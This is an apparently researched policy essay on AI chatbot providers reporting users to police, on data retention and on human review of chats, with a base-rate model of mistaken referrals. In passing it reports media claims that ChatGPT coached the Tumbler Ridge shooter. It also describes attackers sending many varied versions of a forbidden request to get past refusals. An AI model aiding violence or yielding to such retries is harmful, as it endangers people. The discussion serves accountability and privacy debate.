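In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had been writing about gun violence. Employees read the conversations to decide whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but told nobody, because they did not find "credible and imminent planning", as O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later wrote to the Canadian government. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) reports that the software had flagged the conversations several times and that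 employees had debated a referral.

In February 2026 the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After the authorities released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. The company gave that account to the police.

The software had found the first account, and the people who read it decided that it fell below the company's threshold for reporting, so better detection would not have changed the outcome. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so a rule that required an imminent attack might have prevented a report to the police even if the reviewers had thought her dangerous. The ban stopped her from using one account but did nothing about any plan she might have had.

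### Two arrests in Florida

In March 2026, Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst, began telling ChatGPT about a break-up. Over roughly two months, his messages turned into a plan to kill his former girlfriend and then himself. He described weapons he said he had bought and kept track of where she would be. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the messages to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in May (Colton, 2026, *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*).

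Officers went to check on the woman. She told them that Zhou had been harassing her from a series of app-generated phone numbers, and she had saved screenshots. Detectives compared the screenshots with the chats and arrested him on 29 May, about six days after the FBI passed on the records, according to *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿.

The police had received only Zhou's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. An officer who read them saw signs of rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting (IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026)). Leaving out the replies reduces what the police learn about a user, but it can also hide that the assistant had proposed a story or asked a leading question.

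On 13 August Zhou pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats and unlawfully using a communication device. The judge withheld a formal finding of guilt, so Zhou has no felony conviction. He received eight years of probation, two of them with a GPS ankle monitor. The South Korean article *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports his lawyer's statement that he had never owned the guns. Nobody can know whether Zhou would have attacked his victim, but he was already stalking her, and the referral led the police to her and her evidence of it.

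The other arrest was based on much less. Early on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs wrote to Claude that she was about to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* that Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and that employees read them and alerted the authorities. Deputies arrested her at home. She is charged with making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she told officers she used Claude like a diary. Cheon and colleagues, writing in October, could not confirm that she had been indicted or tried.

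Her messages named a target, a weapon and a time, so Anthropic had good reason to tell the police. The case for prosecuting her is weaker, because some threat laws are written on the assumption that the threat reached another person or that another person could see it. She had written to a program, and Anthropic's employees read her messages only because software had flagged them. Zhou, by contrast, had sent his former girlfriend harassing messages, so the stalking charge did not depend on what he had told ChatGPT.

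Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge review the case separately before prosecutors may use a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. Prosecutors could still use it as evidence of another crime under the ordinary rules. The proposal is modeled on an American rule that bars prosecutors from using records of addiction treatment against a patient without a court order or the patient's consent. It would suit the Florida case well, because police could still have gone to the woman's home and looked for the gun, but she would not face prison for a diary entry unless a judge had first considered whether she had done anything to prepare an attack.

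OpenAI has not said how often it reports users to the police unasked, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected*. A Tom's Hardware headline, linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), described the Claude case as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. The known cases are a poor guide to how often companies are wrong, because newspapers seldom cover mistaken reports that lead only to a police visit.

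### What OpenAI changed and what Canada demanded

Some of OpenAI's changes came before the shooting. O'Leary wrote on 26 February 2026 that the company had revised its criteria for reporting users several months earlier, with experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. She said the new rules allowed it to report a user who had not mentioned the target, means or timing of an attack, and that under them it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. She promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of how sensitive the software should be.

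The new criteria make it easier to report someone like Van Rootselaar, but reviewers must also infer more from less evidence. Cheon and colleagues warn that companies may report people for what they might do rather than for plans they have revealed.

Canadian ministers had met OpenAI two days before the letter and left disappointed. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless the company changed quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. In March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reconsider whether the national police should see each message it had flagged in the past year. Sam Altman told Solomon that this work had begun (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Emily Laidlaw, a law professor in Calgary, told The Logic that the matter was delicate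 and that the government could properly write only some of it into law.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. It would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have protocols for crises involving suicide, self-harm or violence (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)). The bill would not require companies to search for harmful content, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*. But a new regulator could issue guidance on when they should contact the police, and could fine a company C$20 million or 5 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*).

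Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions*, an opinion piece, objects to this mixture of unclear duties and heavy penalties. The objection is sound for referrals, because a company that fears a fine for staying silent but not for a mistaken report will report more people. Reuters' *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots, spurred by school shooting* (2026) reports that officials expect the bill to take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, so the guidance would not come before the end of 2028.

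Pressure increased again in September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. British Columbia's attorney general asked for a change to the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)), and Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that fall (The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says* (2026)). If ChatGPT did coach her, its answers were the worst failure, and requiring providers to report users would not correct those answers.

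### Eight criteria for a justified referral

Cheon and colleagues set out what a company would need to show before it breaches a user's confidentiality. A referral that fails a "required" criterion is unjustified. A "presumptive" criterion allows narrow exceptions that the company has published in advance, and a "recommended" criterion adds protection but is not essential.

| Criterion | What it asks for | Strength |
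|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required |
| Imminence | Harm that is about to happen | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | A recognisable person, place or group at risk | Presumptive |
| Judgement | Facts from the conversation, a human reviewer, and published deciding factors | Required |
| Recipient | Police for risks to others, but not for self-harm | Recommended |
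| Minimal information | Only what is needed to prevent the harm | Required |
| Later use | Separate control by the state over punishing the user for the conversation | Recommended |
| Notice | Published rules beforehand; word to the user once the danger has passed | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards |

The researchers derived much of this from three American rules that let people break a confidence to prevent harm: the emergency exception, the federal rules on medical privacy, and California's rules for psychotherapists. The researchers made severity a required criterion because all three require serious harm, and made an identifiable victim a presumptive one because only California's rules require it. They themselves added the requirements for a human reviewer and for published deciding factors.

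The proposed exception treats imminence less strictly than the three rules it draws on. Those rules all require imminence in some form, so a company that followed them could not report a user who had bought a gun for an attack but not yet chosen a date. Under the exception, the company could report that user if a reviewer confirmed that the user meant to attack and realistically could. The company should also report someone who says he will use a knife on a named person tonight, but not someone who writes "I want to kill them" in anger, with no weapon or plan.

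The recommendation not to report self-harm to the police is based on evidence that patients sometimes hide suicidal thoughts because they fear forced treatment. Companies have started to build alternatives. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a feature that lets a user choose a trusted contact. If staff confirm a serious risk of self-harm, the contact gets an alert that doesn't include any of the conversation.

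### What six companies' policies disclose

In October 2026 the researchers collected privacy policies, terms of service, safety notices and policies on police requests, and analysed 27 of them. Three of the researchers separately judged each company on eight points. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgements, and they settled the rest by majority. They left out the later-use criterion because only the state can meet it.

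| Company | When it may share a user's information | Who decides, and on what basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others; a broader policy adds rights and property | Trained staff, from the conversation and past behaviour |
| Microsoft | Danger of death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or customers | The company's belief |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property; its terms also allow reports at its "sole discretion" | A good-faith belief |
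| Meta | Seven kinds of situation, including emergencies, fraud and protecting its property | A good-faith belief |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | A good-faith belief |
| xAI | Protecting anyone's personal safety, or rights and property | Not stated |

OpenAI was the only company to state that people decide on referrals, and the only one to rule out sending self-harm cases to the police. Only Microsoft promised that it passes on "limited information", but it did not define the limit. Meta and Google tell users that people may read their chats, but do not link that reading to a decision to report.

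Five of the six companies have a policy of telling users when a government requests their data, but none promises to tell users about reports it makes on its own initiative. A user may therefore never learn that the provider gave her chats to the police unasked.

OpenAI's good result depends on which of its documents one follows. Its safety notice from April limits referrals to imminent violence against others. Its privacy policy, updated in September, lets it share data with governments to protect its rights and property or because of a breach of its terms. OpenAI does not state which document prevails. The researchers first let the broad policies govern, then decided that a document written specifically about referrals should take precedence and rejudged seven of the 48 points. OpenAI is the only company that limits referrals to imminent violence under the second approach, and no company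 does under the first.

The second approach is more natural, because people usually take a specific rule to qualify a general one. But it is only an inference for users to rely on. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to its privacy policy.

Anthropic's documents are similarly ambiguous. Its policy on government requests makes an exception for emergencies that may cause "imminent physical harm or death". The researchers took this to cover only emergencies in which the police had asked for data, so they gave Anthropic no credit for it. Dellinger thought the same exception explained the Florida referral, which nobody had requested.

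The high agreement shows that the three researchers applied their guidelines consistently, but the guidelines themselves could still be wrong. The study also covers only what companies publish, and a company's reviewers might be more careful than its policy suggests or might ignore the policy.

### How many innocent people a provider might report

Even careful reviewers will report many innocent people if they search a very large population for something very rare. No provider publishes the figures needed to measure this, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

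Suppose a provider has 1.2 billion users, and one in 10 million of them will attack somebody in the coming year. That makes 120 attackers. Suppose also that the software wrongly flags one user in 1,000 during the year, and that reviewers correctly clear 999 of every 1,000 wrong flags. Then:

innocent people reported = users × rate of wrong flags × share of wrong flags that reviewers fail to clear

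= 1,200,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,200

Software and reviewers together wrongly report only one innocent user in a million, but that still amounts to 1,200 innocent people. Even if the provider misses no attacker, it reports at most 120 of them, so only about one report in 11 concerns an attacker.

| What changes | Innocent people reported | Attackers reported, at most | Attackers as a share of reports |
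|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,200 | 120 | 9% |
| One attacker per million users | 1,200 | 1,200 | 50% |
| One attacker per 100 million users | 1,200 | 12 | 1% |
| One wrong flag per 10,000 users | 120 | 120 | 50% |
| One wrong flag per 100 users | 12,000 | 120 | 1% |
| Reviewers clear 9,999 of 10,000 wrong flags | 120 | 120 | 50% |
| Reviewers clear 99 of 100 wrong flags | 12,000 | 120 | 1% |
| Software and staff miss half the attackers | 1,200 | 60 | 5% |
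| The provider has 120 million users | 120 | 12 | 9% |

The size of the company affects how many people are reported, but not the share of reports that are right. That share depends on how rare attackers are and how often the software and reviewers make mistakes. A tenfold improvement in either the software or the reviewers would change the share by the same amount.

The assumptions also affect one another. The software would produce 1.2 million wrong flags a year, or 10,000 for every attacker. Reading them at five minutes each would take 100,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 50 people. Reviewers who see thousands of harmless messages for each dangerous one may come to expect harmless messages. Reviewers who clear nearly all the wrong flags will probably clear some attackers too, as OpenAI's reviewers did in June 2025. If a government responds by demanding that reviewers miss no attackers,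 they will clear fewer wrong flags. If they clear 99 in 100, the number of innocent people reported rises to 12,000 a year.

"Innocent" here means only that the person would not have attacked anyone. Zhou may have been innocent in that sense, but his former girlfriend still benefited from the report. Some in this group will have committed another crime, and others will need help. But many will be novelists, people with bad tempers, or people frightened by thoughts they would never act on.

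Ten mistaken reports for each attacker might be acceptable if the police responded with a calm visit and kept no lasting record, but would be much harder to accept if officers arrived with guns drawn. The number of lives saved would also be lower than the number of attackers reported, because police cannot always hold a person who has not yet done anything.

### A therapist's duty or a librarian's silence

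The best-known argument for requiring providers to act comes from psychotherapy. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly held the patient. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that when a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

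Cheon and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by the legal scholar Lior for a narrow duty of this kind for AI companies, which courts would apply case by case. There are good reasons for it. A provider may be the only one who knows of a plan, and a telephone call is a small burden compared with the loss of a life. It would be strange if a therapist had to act on a threat while a company that had read the same words, and had already banned their author, was free to do nothing. American courts may soon have to consider such a duty. Jennifer Granick of the ACLU expects more lawsuits over companies' responsibility to report users, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks*.

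But a therapist has professional training and knows the patient. She can ask what he meant and see him again the next day, whereas a reviewer reads a stranger's words and cannot ask him anything. The therapist also learns of the danger because the patient tells her during treatment, and *Tarasoff* did not require her to search for dangerous people she had never met. A provider learns of the danger by having software scan everyone's conversations.

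That search conflicts with the library norm more than anything else providers do here. The American Library Association tells staff to report illegal behaviour they observe, and a librarian who heard a patron say he was going to shoot his landlord could call the police without breaking this norm. But librarians refuse to monitor what people read in order to find suspects, which is what the FBI wanted them to do in the 1980s. Strictly applied, the norm would allow many reports to the police but forbid the monitoring that leads to them.

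That would be too strict for an AI provider, because an assistant, unlike a library book, can help plan an attack. A provider needs some way to notice when its product is being misused, and employees who discover a murder plan this way should not have to ignore it. Because scanning is meant to catch misuse, software may look for attempts to get help with violence, but it should not search people's reading, politics or private anger for signs that they might become violent. A question about the history of school shootings would then have the same protection as a book on the subject.

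The law should require reports in fewer cases than it permits them. The duty could begin when a trained reviewer has concluded that an identifiable person or place faces serious and imminent danger, much as the duty to report child abuse material begins when a provider knows of it. A court would judge whether the company acted reasonably on its reviewers' conclusions, not whether its software should have detected more. A company could avoid this duty by reviewing fewer conversations, but a duty to search would be worse, because it would punish companies for every attacker they missed and push them towards the 12,000 mistaken reports.

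Providers that make referrals should also have to publish how many conversations their software flags, how many their staff read, how many they report, and how many of those reports the police find credible. Legislators could then replace the assumptions in the calculation with real figures.

Under such a rule, OpenAI would not have had to report Van Rootselaar in June 2025, because its reviewers saw no imminent plan. It would have been allowed to report her if her messages had shown preparations for an attack, such as buying a gun. If they showed only a preoccupation with violence, the rule would have kept the police from learning about someone who later killed people, to protect the much larger number who write such things and never hurt anyone.

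## What providers store, for how long, and who may read it

Detectives, opposing lawyers and a provider's own reviewers can read a chat only while a copy exists. Libraries apply the same principle when they erase the borrower's name from the record of a returned book.

Google eventually did something similar with location history, moving the data onto users' phones so that it could no longer answer geofence warrants. According to Pfefferkorn, these warrants had grown to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States after it began complying with them. The move protected every user at once, and Google made it without winning a case or waiting for a new law.

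The record still exists on the phone, however, and police who suspect its owner can get a warrant for it. AI providers can't simply copy the change, because a phone can look up where its owner was last Tuesday by itself, while most assistants need a powerful server to answer a question. The provider has to receive the woman's question about the lump, but it doesn't have to keep it until next month.

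### Current terms for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

The terms below apply to ordinary users unless otherwise noted in the table. Those for Gemini come from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* of 13 October 2026 and its FAQ, updated on 26 October. Those for ChatGPT come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, updated in early November 2026, and its undated page on consumer data. Those for Anthropic come from two undated pages, *How long do you store my data?* and, for businesses, *How long do you store my organization's data?* The entries on default training rely on Christakis, who checked the settings in February 2026.

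| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | 18 months; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | No automatic expiry stated; de-identified copies for up to 5 years if the user allows training |
| After the user deletes a chat | Off OpenAI's systems within 30 days, with exceptions | Copies that reviewers have read stay for up to 3 years | Off Anthropic's systems within 30 days, with exceptions |
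| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | 72 hours | Never used for training; no separate period stated |
| Training by default | Yes | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | Yes |
| Human review | Staff and outside companies, for abuse, support, legal matters and, unless the user opts out, training | Staff and outside companies, for quality and safety; safety review continues with "Keep activity" off | Possible, for example when software flags a chat |
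| Flagged chats | Longer if security requires it | Longer if security requires it | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 |
| Business accounts | No training by default; the organisation can set a retention policy | Separate terms | API chats deleted within 30 days, with exceptions; no training without permission |

Deleting a conversation does not always remove everything the provider has stored. If the woman deletes her ChatGPT conversation about the lump, her scan report may remain, because OpenAI stores files saved to a user's Library separately from the chat. If a reviewer has read her Gemini conversation, deleting it does not delete the reviewed copy. A court can also suspend deletion for all of a provider's users, as one did with OpenAI in 2025.

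Rating an answer can override a privacy setting. Christakis found that OpenAI and xAI may train on a whole conversation if the user rates one reply thumbs up or down, even if she has opted out of training. If a Gemini user has turned off "Keep activity" and then submits feedback, Google also receives the last 24 hours of her chats and may keep them for three years. Anthropic keeps feedback data for five years, down from the ten that Mireshghallah and Li quoted in 2025.

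Anthropic's five-year period for training data is also recent. Until September 2025, the company trained on consumer chats only when users had submitted feedback. It then asked existing users to decide by 8 October whether it could train on their chats, with the setting switched on by default. The new terms apply to new chats and to old ones that users resume. Users who refuse keep the earlier limit of 30 days on Anthropic's internal systems, so the choice about training also affects how long the company stores their chats. If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic does not keep it for the five years, but deletion cannot undo training that has already used it.

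Such a model might repeat the chat to somebody else. Christakis cites researchers at Stanford and Yale who got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. They could prompt the model with words from the book, though, and a stranger trying to extract the woman's scan report would not know how the report began. A stranger is probably more likely to read her report while reviewing chats than to get it from a model's answer.

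### What researchers found in the policies

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They sorted the contents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work.

All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence was thin for Amazon, whose privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Four of the six also appeared to train on children's chats. The researchers inferred this for three of the four because those companies allowed teenage users and did not mention treating their data differently.

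The researchers classed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. The other three had time limits, but every company seemed to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Only Microsoft described removing specific details, such as names, phone numbers and addresses, before training.

Users would have had trouble finding out what providers stored, for how long, and who could read it. OpenAI's rules were spread over at least six documents, and most companies put important facts in secondary pages rather than in the main policy. Companies usually excluded business customers' data from training by default, while ordinary users had to search for that protection.

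Christakis reached similar conclusions about ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in 2026, but looked more closely at the drawbacks of opting out. Gemini users who turn off "Keep activity" to avoid training also lose their saved chats. ChatGPT users can turn off training and keep their history, so Google's arrangement is not a technical necessity. DeepSeek told users they could opt out but did not clearly explain how. Grok users on X could refuse training through a setting, but X's terms of January 2026 gave the company a licence to use prompts and answers "for any purpose".

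He recommends separating the three decisions, so that a user could keep her history while refusing training, and neither choice would change how long the company stored her chats. That seems right, and the companies would lose little apart from training data.

Both studies examined what companies had published, and neither could check what they did with the chats.

### Who reads the chats

OpenAI lets authorised staff and outside companies see users' chats for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It logs each access and allows access only to people who need it. It also sends selected chats to outside companies for labelling, which usually means a person judges the quality of the answers.

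In September 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that hundreds of people do this work. She noted that the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data must tell users. That month, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, because "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

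OpenAI will presumably answer that it discloses the practice on its help pages. The strength of that answer may depend largely on whether users can consent to something they would have to go looking for. Of the five services Christakis compared, only Gemini warned users in the chat interface not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The warning is honest, but the woman with the lump can't follow it and still get a useful answer, because she has to describe her symptoms.

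Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. This helps, but the content of a chat can still reveal who the user is. King and colleagues cite an investigation in which contractors working for Meta said they routinely saw identifying details in chats. The reporters identified at least one user from the material.

### Ten questions a day

The number of questions a provider has on file depends on how many the user asks and how long it keeps them:

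questions on file = questions per day × days kept

For someone who asks ten questions a day, this gives:

| Retention period | Questions on file |
|---|---|
| 72 hours | 30 |
| 30 days | 300 |
| 18 months | 5,475 |
| 5 years | 18,250 |

If she never deletes anything and the provider sets no limit, the total passes 36,000 in ten years.

The retention period also determines how long any one question is at risk. Suppose a thief copies the provider's database once, on a random day in the five years after the woman asks about the lump. The chance that her question is still there is 30 in 1,825, or less than 2 per cent, under 30-day retention, and 100 per cent under five-year retention. If the five-year copies are de-identified, as Anthropic's are, the thief would have to recognise her from the details instead of searching for her name.

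Short retention protects users less against the police, who can order a provider to preserve an account as soon as they suspect someone. It matters most when the police request records late. The investigators in Maine, for example, sought ChatGPT records that were about five months old. If OpenAI had deleted all chats after 30 days, it would ordinarily no longer have had the question about Sherlock Holmes. Anyone who argues for a deletion rule has to accept that it would have protected the suspect in that child abuse case as well as the woman.

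### Ways to keep less or see less

A provider can separate identity from text by storing chats under a random code and removing names and numbers from them. In April 2026 OpenAI released a free model that finds and redacts such details, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). But the details a filter leaves in place could still identify the woman. De-identifying a chat can also leave her unable to have it deleted. OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days excludes those it has already separated from an account, since it may no longer be able to tell which ones were hers.

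Aggregate analysis lets staff see totals without opening individual chats. Software sorts conversations by subject and reports, for example, that 40,000 people asked about breast lumps this week. It should leave out totals for small groups, because a report that one person in a village had asked would identify that person. It can also add a small random number to each total, so that nobody can tell from it whether a particular person's chat was included. The software still has to process every chat, however, and if the provider keeps the originals, authorities can obtain them with a warrant.

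A user can avoid the provider by running a model on her own computer. Christakis points out that this rules out training, human review and advertising by the provider. The models that fit on a home computer are usually weaker, often lack web search and memory, and require some technical skill. The chats remain on the computer, where police and opposing lawyers can find them. If the model searches the web for her, the search engine still receives the query.

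Sealed hardware is meant to combine the power of a server with the privacy of a home computer. The user's device first checks a cryptographic proof of which software the server is running, then encrypts the question so that only that server's protected chip can open it. The chip answers the question and erases it, and the company that owns the server cannot see what the chip is processing. Christakis gives two working examples in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*: Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. The company can still see that a device connected, when it connected, and roughly how much data it sent. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspects the software, because a flaw in the chip or the software could expose everything.

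Encrypted history protects stored chats. The provider holds the user's old chats in scrambled form and only her devices have the key, so a thief or a detective who got the files from the provider could not read them. But the server needs readable text whenever the assistant answers a question or looks up an old conversation, so encryption alone does not protect a chat in use. Adding sealed hardware would provide most of the missing protection. If the user lost her key, she would lose her history too, and anyone who unlocked her phone could read all her old chats.

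### Sealed Mode

Christakis proposes that providers combine several of these methods in a separate, clearly labelled part of the app for sensitive subjects, starting with health and wellbeing. In this "Sealed Mode", the provider would by default:

- not train on the conversations, apart from narrow safety exceptions announced in advance
- keep anything the assistant remembers apart from the rest of the service, where the user can see and delete it
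- show no advertisements and use nothing from the conversations to choose advertisements elsewhere
- delete the conversations quickly
- let staff read them only in exceptional cases, under set criteria and with a record of each access
- limit staff permissions strictly and have independent reviewers check them from time to time

Sealed Mode restricts what the company can do with a conversation, whereas a temporary chat mainly keeps it out of the user's own history. A patient using Sealed Mode could still return to the same subject over several months. Companies might declare that they offer the mode, earn a certificate from a standards body, or answer to a regulator. Christakis does not choose among these options but insists on some independent check.

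The proposal would give the woman most of what she needs if she remembered to use it. People do not always know when a conversation is about to become sensitive. She might begin by asking how to sleep better and mention the lump ten minutes later. The app could offer to move her to the sealed part when its software detects a medical subject, but by then the ordinary service would already have received her question.

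A mode reserved for health questions would leave out someone asking whether he would lose his house in bankruptcy, and opening it would reveal to the company that a user had a health problem. Libraries avoid both problems by protecting every loan equally. Sealed Mode would come closer to the library norm if it were the default and users had to turn it off to share more.

### What providers need the records for

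The most serious reason for keeping chats is that some misuse can't be detected from a single chat. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be spread over many accounts. Software that checks each request and immediately deletes it would miss these patterns.

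For these reasons, Anthropic began in June 2026 to keep chats with its most capable models for 30 days. This applies even to organisations that previously had "zero data retention", under which a provider deletes each exchange once it has processed it. By default, no employee can read the stored chats. A small group of approved reviewers can read a chat in certain cases, such as when software flags it, and a log they cannot alter records every access.

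Many customers objected to Anthropic's retention requirement. Microsoft was among the companies that restricted their own use of the models, according to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. In August OpenAI announced a different approach, which Axios contrasted with Anthropic's in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the customer holds either the stored chats or the only keys to them. Software looks for patterns across the chats and sends OpenAI the type and severity of any danger, but not the text. OpenAI's staff still examine images that may show child sexual abuse, which the company must report by law.

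About two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that logs can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, and the customer's security staff review whatever the software flags. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the models with zero retention. Willing warns buyers to ask what "zero" doesn't cover, since a provider may still keep technical data and safety signals.

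Both systems are for organisations. A bank can investigate an alert about one of its own employees, but a man using a chatbot on his own account has no employer to do this. If he is planning to shoot his landlord, somebody at the provider may need to read his messages. Even so, the systems undermine the claim that a provider must be able to read everyone's chats to find the dangerous ones. Software could search encrypted consumer chats in much the same way and unlock a conversation for a reviewer only when it found signs of serious misuse.

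Each purpose that providers give for keeping chats requires something different:

| Purpose | What the provider needs | Sufficient period |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the question | Text the model can read | Until it has answered |
| Detecting patterns of abuse | Text that software can read, with a code linking chats from the same account | 30 days |
| Investigating a flagged incident | The relevant text and the user's identity | Until the case closes, up to a fixed maximum |
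| Improving models | Text without identifying details, from users who agreed | Until training and testing end |
| The user's own history and memory | Text that only the user can unlock | As long as she wants |

Anthropic itself chose 30 days for the models whose misuse worries it most, so it is hard to see why a search for abuse in ordinary chats would need longer. An investigation can take much longer, and a short limit could destroy evidence it needs. The police in Tumbler Ridge received the gunwoman's second ChatGPT account only after the shooting. If OpenAI had deleted all unflagged chats after 30 days, much of that account might already have been gone.

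Improving models is the weakest reason for keeping identifiable text. Engineers want to know which answers failed, but rarely who received them. They may reasonably keep a training set for a while to find out why a model produces bad answers. But OpenAI and Anthropic already train their models without most of their business customers' chats, and could ask consumers for permission instead of relying on a default that many never notice. The companies would get fewer chats, probably from a less varied group of people, and might have to pay some users to contribute.

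Many users want to keep their history, and deleting it after 30 days would annoy people who return to a long project or keep track of an illness. But they do not need the provider to be able to read it. With an encrypted history, the woman could keep her conversation about the lump for ten years, and after the first 30 days, police would have to bring their warrant to her to read it.

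## How the assistant itself should behave

The assistant's own conduct needs rules too. Deleting or encrypting chats keeps them from other people, but the assistant could still mention a woman's lump while she is sharing her screen, or type her diagnosis into a search engine.

Declining to answer, telling somebody else, and keeping a record are three separate acts. A librarian who refuses to help a man build a bomb withholds information from him but doesn't expose him to anyone. A librarian who finds him the book and then telephones the police gives him more help than the first but breaks a confidence. A third who writes down his question exposes him only if somebody later reads the note.

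When an assistant refuses a request, the user often can't tell whether software has also flagged the message for the provider's staff. Still, a confidentiality norm gives little reason to object to refusals themselves.

### The reference interview

People rarely ask a librarian for exactly what they need. The woman with the lump might ask where the medical books are. The librarian then talks with her to find out what she wants to know, so as not to send her to a shelf of surgery textbooks. Librarians call this conversation the reference interview.

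Writers on the subject allow librarians to ask about a reader's purpose, though the usual summary is that librarians ask what a reader needs and not why. Robert Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, included the reader's objective and motivation among five things a librarian should try to learn, because the purpose often decides which answer is useful. Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney (1986), in *Neutral Questioning*, preferred open questions about what the reader is trying to do, since a blunt "why?" can sound like prying. A reader who doesn't give a reason should still get help.

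Someone who asks an assistant how much paracetamol is dangerous may be a parent whose toddler has found the packet, or may be thinking about suicide. The assistant could ask why they want to know, but a person in danger may lie, and an honest reply adds a motive to a stored record. It would do better to ask whether anyone has already taken any and how old they are, because the answers change the advice. It can also give everyone the safe daily limit and tell them to get medical help at once after an overdose, even if they feel well. That response suits both the parent and the person in despair without requiring either to explain why they asked.

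### Hauptman's bomb question

In a test described in *Professionalism or Culpability?* (1976), Robert Hauptman visited 13 public and academic libraries and asked for information on building a small explosive device, adding that he wanted to know whether it could blow up an ordinary suburban house. No librarian refused on ethical grounds. Hauptman was dismayed and argued that they had put supplying information ahead of their responsibility to society. Robert Dowd later tried a similar test with a question about freebasing cocaine and got much the same result.

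The librarians seem to have made no attempt to judge Hauptman. He had no plans to blow anything up, but they might have helped a real bomber just as readily. Thirteen visits by one man are also weak evidence about a whole profession.

An assistant has more reason to refuse than the librarians had, because it could suggest substitutes for ingredients the man cannot buy and explain why his first attempt failed. It can also consider his remark about the house, which he volunteered. The experiment gives much less support to reporting people, because if all 13 librarians had called the police, they would have reported an innocent man 13 times.

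### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the character and conduct it wants from Claude. *Claude’s Constitution* includes privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh, along with access to information and the prevention of harm.

They also ask Claude to think of its answers as policies. Claude usually can't check who is asking, so it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that is best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million meant harm. Others are fine to answer even if most senders meant harm, because they could do little harm with the answer.

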